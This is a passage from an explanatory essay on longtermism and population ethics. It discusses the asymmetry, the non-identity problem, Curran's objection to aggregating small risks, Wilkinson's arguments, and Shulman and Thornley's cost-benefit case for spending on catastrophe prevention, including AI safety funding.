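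A defender could say that happy lives offset miserable ones but never add up to a reason for creating people. Survival would then be neutral with regard to future generations, if there were enough happiness to offset the misery. But she would have to explain why happiness can offset misery yet has no value by itself.

Comparing outcomes by looking only at the people who exist in both raises another difficulty. The table gives the welfare of three possible people, with a dash where a person never exists. All the lives are good.

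| | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 2 | 1 | – |
| Second outcome | – | 2 | 1 |
| Third outcome | 1 | – | 2 |

The second outcome is better than the first for Bob, the third is better than the second for Cat, and the first is better than the third for Ann. So whichever outcome we choose, another is better.

Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, tries to build the asymmetry into a complete theory of what we ought to do. He proposes principles that reduce any choice under uncertainty to choices without uncertainty, and any choice affecting many people to choices affecting one. The principles are compatible with total utilitarianism when the same people will exist whatever we do, so a believer in the asymmetry can still add up welfare in those cases. He sets out several versions of the theory and suggests a new way to handle intransitive judgements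 about what we ought to choose.

The far future can still be important under the asymmetry. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, credits Thomas with showing that various theories that include the asymmetry lead to longtermism. Someone who sees no reason to create happy people can still have strong reasons to prevent future misery and to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway.

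### Lock-in and the non-identity problem

Person-affecting views weaken the case for preventing extinction more than the case for preventing bad values from becoming permanent. As Greaves and MacAskill note, a civilisation will exist either way in the second case, so work on lock-in mainly changes how well people live. If life under a permanent dictatorship would be worse than not existing, the asymmetry gives a strong reason to prevent such a dictatorship.

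However, the dictatorship would change which people are born. A slight change in when a couple conceives produces a different child, and a change of regime would alter that timing for nearly every couple. After a few generations, the futures with and without the dictatorship would have almost nobody in common. A woman whose life under the dictatorship was drab but worth living couldn't say that the dictatorship had made her worse off, because she would never have existed otherwise. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

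Parfit illustrated the non-identity problem with a community that uses up its resources. Life is slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries more, but none of the later people would have existed if the community had conserved. On a narrow person-affecting view, which compares how each person fares only with how that same person would otherwise have fared, the community has not made things worse for those later people.

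Greaves and MacAskill use climate change to argue that we can have obligations to future people even if our choices affect who is born. Almost all of the expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and any policy that reduces it will also change which people are born. If that cancelled our obligations, governments would have no duty to protect the welfare of later generations from climate change, which Greaves and MacAskill consider clearly wrong.

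A wide person-affecting view avoids the problem by matching the people in one future with those in the other, even if they are different people. Suppose that a free society would contain 100 people, each with a welfare of 10, and a dictatorship would contain 100 different people, each with a welfare of 6. Matching them one to one gives a loss of 4 per pair under the dictatorship. Extinction leaves nobody to match with the people who would otherwise have lived, so their absence still doesn't count as a loss.

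Wide views and total utilitarianism can give different rankings when futures differ in population. If the dictatorship contained 200 people, its total welfare would be 1,200, compared with 1,000 for the free society, so a total utilitarian would prefer the dictatorship. On a wide view, the free society would still be better, because the extra 100 people don't count. But a wide view doesn't change the estimate if the two futures have similar populations and differ only in quality, as we can suppose in the lock-in example with a margin of 40 over bednets.

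### Many small claims against one large one

Even if future people matter as much as we do, each of them may gain very little from our efforts. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) sets aside the non-identity problem and grants that work on the far future does the most good in expectation. She doubts that this makes it right to choose such work over helping people who would otherwise certainly die.

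Her argument begins with a train about to run over an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but all the passengers will then be late. It seems wrong to let the man die however many passengers there are, even though with enough of them, the sum of their inconvenience would be greater than the harm of one death. Nobody experiences that sum, and weighing delays against the man's life seems disrespectful to him.

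Theories that reject such sums compare individuals' claims instead. A fully non-aggregative theory compares them one by one and requires us to satisfy the strongest. A partially aggregative theory adds claims together, but only those strong enough to be relevant to the strongest one. It might permit saving ten people from quadriplegia rather than one person from death, but no number of delays would outweigh a death.

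Curran applies these theories to a philanthropist, Arthur, who has two options. Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients, or he can fund AI security research in a country of 100 million people, where there is a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country. The research would halve that risk, so it would save 10⁸ × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 50 lives in expectation.

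Curran first judges the options by people's prospects beforehand, or ex ante. Each patient's chance of survival rises from zero to almost 100%, while each citizen's rises by one in two million. On a fully non-aggregative theory, Arthur should therefore treat the patients. The same is true on a partially aggregative theory unless the citizens' claims are relevant, and she argues that they are not. If Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road, he ought to cross and help, despite a tiny risk of being killed by a car. Someone who ought to accept such a risk to save another person's life can't weigh it against that person's claim to be rescued.

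Judging by outcomes afterwards, or ex post, means asking what harm somebody will suffer rather than what risk each person runs. This would help the case for the research if every citizen faced a separate one-in-a-million risk. About 100 would then die without the research and 50 with it, and Arthur could tell the patients that he was letting them die to save 50 others. But in Curran's case, the catastrophe kills either everyone or nobody, so there is no outcome in which the research saves 50 people. She counts 100 million possible deaths and discounts each by the chance that the research will make no difference, which again leaves every claim tiny. Arthur can be almost certain that if he funds the research, ten people will die and he will have saved nobody.

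One reply is to decide which claims are relevant before discounting them. One death is clearly relevant to another, so we could add up the 100 million possible deaths, discount the total and arrive at 50 lives. Curran answers with the example of a flight path over a remote island, which would save many passengers time but expose the island's only inhabitant to a minute risk that a plane will fall on him. Most of us would allow the flights. But if we judged relevance before discounting, no amount of time saved could count against his possible death, and we would have to forbid the flights however small the risk.

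The argument also affects the bednet benchmark. If a net costs $5 and protects two people, the $4,000 that saves one life protects 1,600 people, and each person's risk of death falls by only 1 in 1,600. Under a fully non-aggregative theory that compares individuals' prospects, we should therefore treat one dying patient rather than distribute any number of nets. Judging by outcomes avoids this, because malaria deaths are largely independent of one another, so a donor who buys enough nets can be confident of saving somebody. A critic who wants to favour nets over AI safety should therefore judge by outcomes.

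Greaves and MacAskill reply that rejecting sums of small benefits has implausible consequences in other cases. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make almost no difference to any one other person, and the same is true of someone deciding whether to vote or reduce her carbon emissions. They think people are required to act in at least some of these cases, and that the high total stakes are the natural explanation. But they admit that none of these cases involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, whereas Arthur must do so to fund the research.

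Curran accepts that her reasoning may also rule out much ordinary protection against natural disasters. She still finds it plausible that we must save the man on the track and that we are permitted to guard against catastrophes, but she suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently allow both.

The force of Curran's argument depends partly on what counts as one choice. If $1 billion lowers everyone's risk by one in 100,000, an equally cost-effective $100 billion programme would lower it by one in 1,000. That is a larger benefit than each person gets from a net in the example above. The argument is therefore more troubling for a single donor than for a society planning its whole defence against catastrophe. Yet it would be strange if the whole programme were right and the individual grants within it were wrong.

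### When do high stakes create a duty?

Curran's objection leaves open whether preventing catastrophe has the best consequences. Greaves and MacAskill argue from good consequences to a duty without assuming consequentialism. Their first premise, the principle behind the drowning child case, is that one ought to choose a near-best option if the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint forbids it and the sacrifice is comparatively minor. Their second is that the most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions. If both premises are true, and every near-best option is also near-best for the far future, then in those decisions we have a duty to choose an option that is near-best for the far future.

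The first premise is plausible because most people think high stakes can override ordinary moral permissions and rules. Kant held that one may not lie even to save a friend's life, and critics object that he ignored the stakes. In wartime, people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. The premise still allows some absolute limits. Greaves and MacAskill say one may always be permitted to save one's own child, and they deny that their argument would justify atrocities. They say France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

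Special obligations make the second premise harder to defend. People owe things to their families, and a government may owe its citizens hospitals and schools before it owes anything to people in the distant future. We could represent this by counting present people a hundred times as much as future people. The restricted margin for AI safety would then fall from 4,000 to 40, and the margin based on a 1% credence in lasting safety would fall from 34 to 0.34. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible partiality is strong enough to defeat longtermism, but their view is more convincing for their larger estimates than for these.

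But some obligations hold even when breaking them would do more good. A person who has promised to repay a loan can't keep the money because she has found a better use for it. If a government's obligations to its citizens are like that, they are a serious constraint, and the second premise fails for much of its budget. The argument is stronger when someone has already decided to give money away and only has to choose a charity.

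A discount on welfare for time alone compounds, unlike a fixed preference for contemporaries. At 1% a year, a child's suffering in 300 years counts about a twentieth as much as the same suffering today, and in 3,000 years almost nothing. Economists are more divided about such a discount than moral philosophers are. In one survey of specialists, cited by Greaves and MacAskill, 38% supported a rate of zero.

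There may also be a limit to how much morality can demand. Choosing one charity over another requires little sacrifice, but the argument could also require a donor to give more. If every $100 saves a hundred lives, the stakes are still enormous after she has given away most of her income. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if required sacrifice is capped, society and most people in rich countries are far below the cap. This is a good reason to do more than we do now, but a capped duty is much weaker than the claim about value, because people who reach the cap may spend the rest of their money as they like, however many future lives are at stake.

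Greaves and MacAskill also limit their claim about the size of the stakes. They say the stakes are high enough "at least on our main and low estimates", both of which rely on some chance that humanity will settle space, but they don't make the same claim for the restricted estimate.

### How much must a critic deny?

Wilkinson argues that rejecting total utilitarianism or expected value theory is not enough on its own to dismiss longtermism, though many critics think it is. A critic who wants to dismiss it without examining how many future people there will be, or how much we can help them, must also hold that a chance of up to one in 1,000 of improving the far future could never be better than a certain benefit to everyone alive now, however many people success would help and however much it would help them.

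Wilkinson starts with a choice without risk. In the first outcome, present people have great lives and many more later people have okay lives. In the second, present people have okay lives and later people have great ones, but the later people are different individuals from those in the first. A critic who thinks the second outcome can never be better must give up some attractive principles.

For example, the second outcome can have more total welfare, higher average welfare and less inequality than the first. It seems strange that an outcome could have all three advantages and not be better, though some theories, including some person-affecting views, accept this.

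Three other principles lead to the same conclusion: it makes no difference which individuals have which lives; one outcome is better than another if the same people exist in both and it is better for some and worse for none; and "better than" is transitive. Suppose there is one present person and two later ones, and let 1 stand for a great life and 0 for an okay one. The first outcome is (1, 0, 0). The second is (0, 1, 1), and its later people are different from those in the first. Since identities don't matter, the second is exactly as good as (1, 1, 0) with the people from the first. That is better than (1, 0, 0), because one person gains and nobody loses, so the second outcome is better than the first.

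A person-affecting critic will reject the principle that identities don't matter. Wilkinson therefore replaces it with a weaker one, that any two outcomes with the same number of people are comparable, meaning that one is better or they are equally good. The critic's view is still inconsistent with the remaining principles. The inconsistency resembles the cycle of Ann, Bob and Cat, in which each pair of outcomes shares only one person. To avoid it, the critic must give up transitivity, deny that outcomes with the same number of people are always comparable, or deny that helping some people without making anyone else worse off is an improvement.

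Wilkinson then adds risk. Suppose everyone in the future could either have a great life for certain or take a gamble with a one-in-1,000 chance of a fantastic life and an okay life otherwise. The gamble gives each person higher expected welfare if a fantastic life is more than 1,000 times as far above an okay life as a great life is. It must then be better overall if we accept that an option is better when it involves the same people, improves some people's prospects and worsens nobody's. A critic can reject expected welfare as a guide to what is good for a person, but Wilkinson shows that the critic must then be timid in the same way as someone who refuses one of the devil's tickets.

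These results are a serious problem for critics who think they can refute longtermism by philosophical argument alone. But they only show that, if the principles are true, some possible choice favours the far future. They don't show that we face such a choice, and Wilkinson concludes that people who reject longtermism should appeal to facts about the world. His results also concern which outcomes and prospects are better, so they don't answer Curran's argument, which is about what we are permitted to do.

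These arguments give weaker support to the value of preventing extinction. Wilkinson extends them to larger future populations by adding a principle about people with excellent lives. If outcome A is better than outcome B, adding such a person to A can't make it worse than B. But both outcomes in his proofs contain later generations, so the proofs don't directly cover a choice between having future generations and having none. That choice matters most to someone who thinks the absence of happy people is no loss.

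### If only people alive today count

Suppose we ignore future generations completely. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, spending $1 billion to lower its probability by 0.00001 saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Malaria nets save a life for $4,000, so they do about three times as much good per dollar.

Even $12,500 may be too low, because some people alive today will die of other causes before a catastrophe happens. If a catastrophe is equally likely in every year of the century and people have an average of 50 years left, about half of them will still be alive when it happens, which raises the cost to $25,000 per life.

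But the ranking depends on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumption that the risk from AI is 0.1%. If the risk is 5%, the median answer in the surveys they cite, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the money saves four million present people in expectation, at $250 each. That is sixteen times as many lives as the same money would save through bed nets, or eight times as many after allowing for people who die before the catastrophe. A donor with these beliefs can fund AI safety without deciding whether it is good to create happy people, though she still has to believe that the money would help rather than harm.

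Governments pay far more to save a life than GiveWell's donors do. In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. This analysis values safety by what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower that risk by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life in expectation. US government agencies use figures of roughly this size.

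A government may count only its own citizens, which makes the same $1 billion look less effective.

| Whose lives count | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 340 million Americans | 3,400 | $294,000 |
| A country of 10 million | 100 | $10 million |

At $10 million per life, the United States gets $34 billion in benefits from spending $1 billion, so the spending would be worthwhile even if it were thirty times less effective. A country of ten million people would only break even, and would do better to share the cost with others. This reasoning depends on adding up very small reductions in risk, so someone persuaded by Curran may reject it along with longtermism. But a government that already adds up small reductions in risk to decide on road safety has no obvious reason not to do the same for catastrophes.

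Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. They also think the cost-benefit policy would be acceptable in a democracy, whereas the usual longtermist argument would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation. If each of 10¹⁴ future lives is worth $10 million, a one-in-100,000 reduction in extinction risk is worth $10¹⁶, roughly a hundred times what the world economy produces in a year. If only people alive today count, the same reduction is worth at most $800 billion.

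Shulman and Thornley's case also gives little support to projects that would mainly benefit later generations, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. They suggest that governments could fund some of these projects because citizens are willing to pay something for humanity's future, though probably only a modest amount. And if only present lives count, then in Parfit's comparison, preventing the war that kills 99% of people is worth 99% as much as preventing the war that kills everyone.
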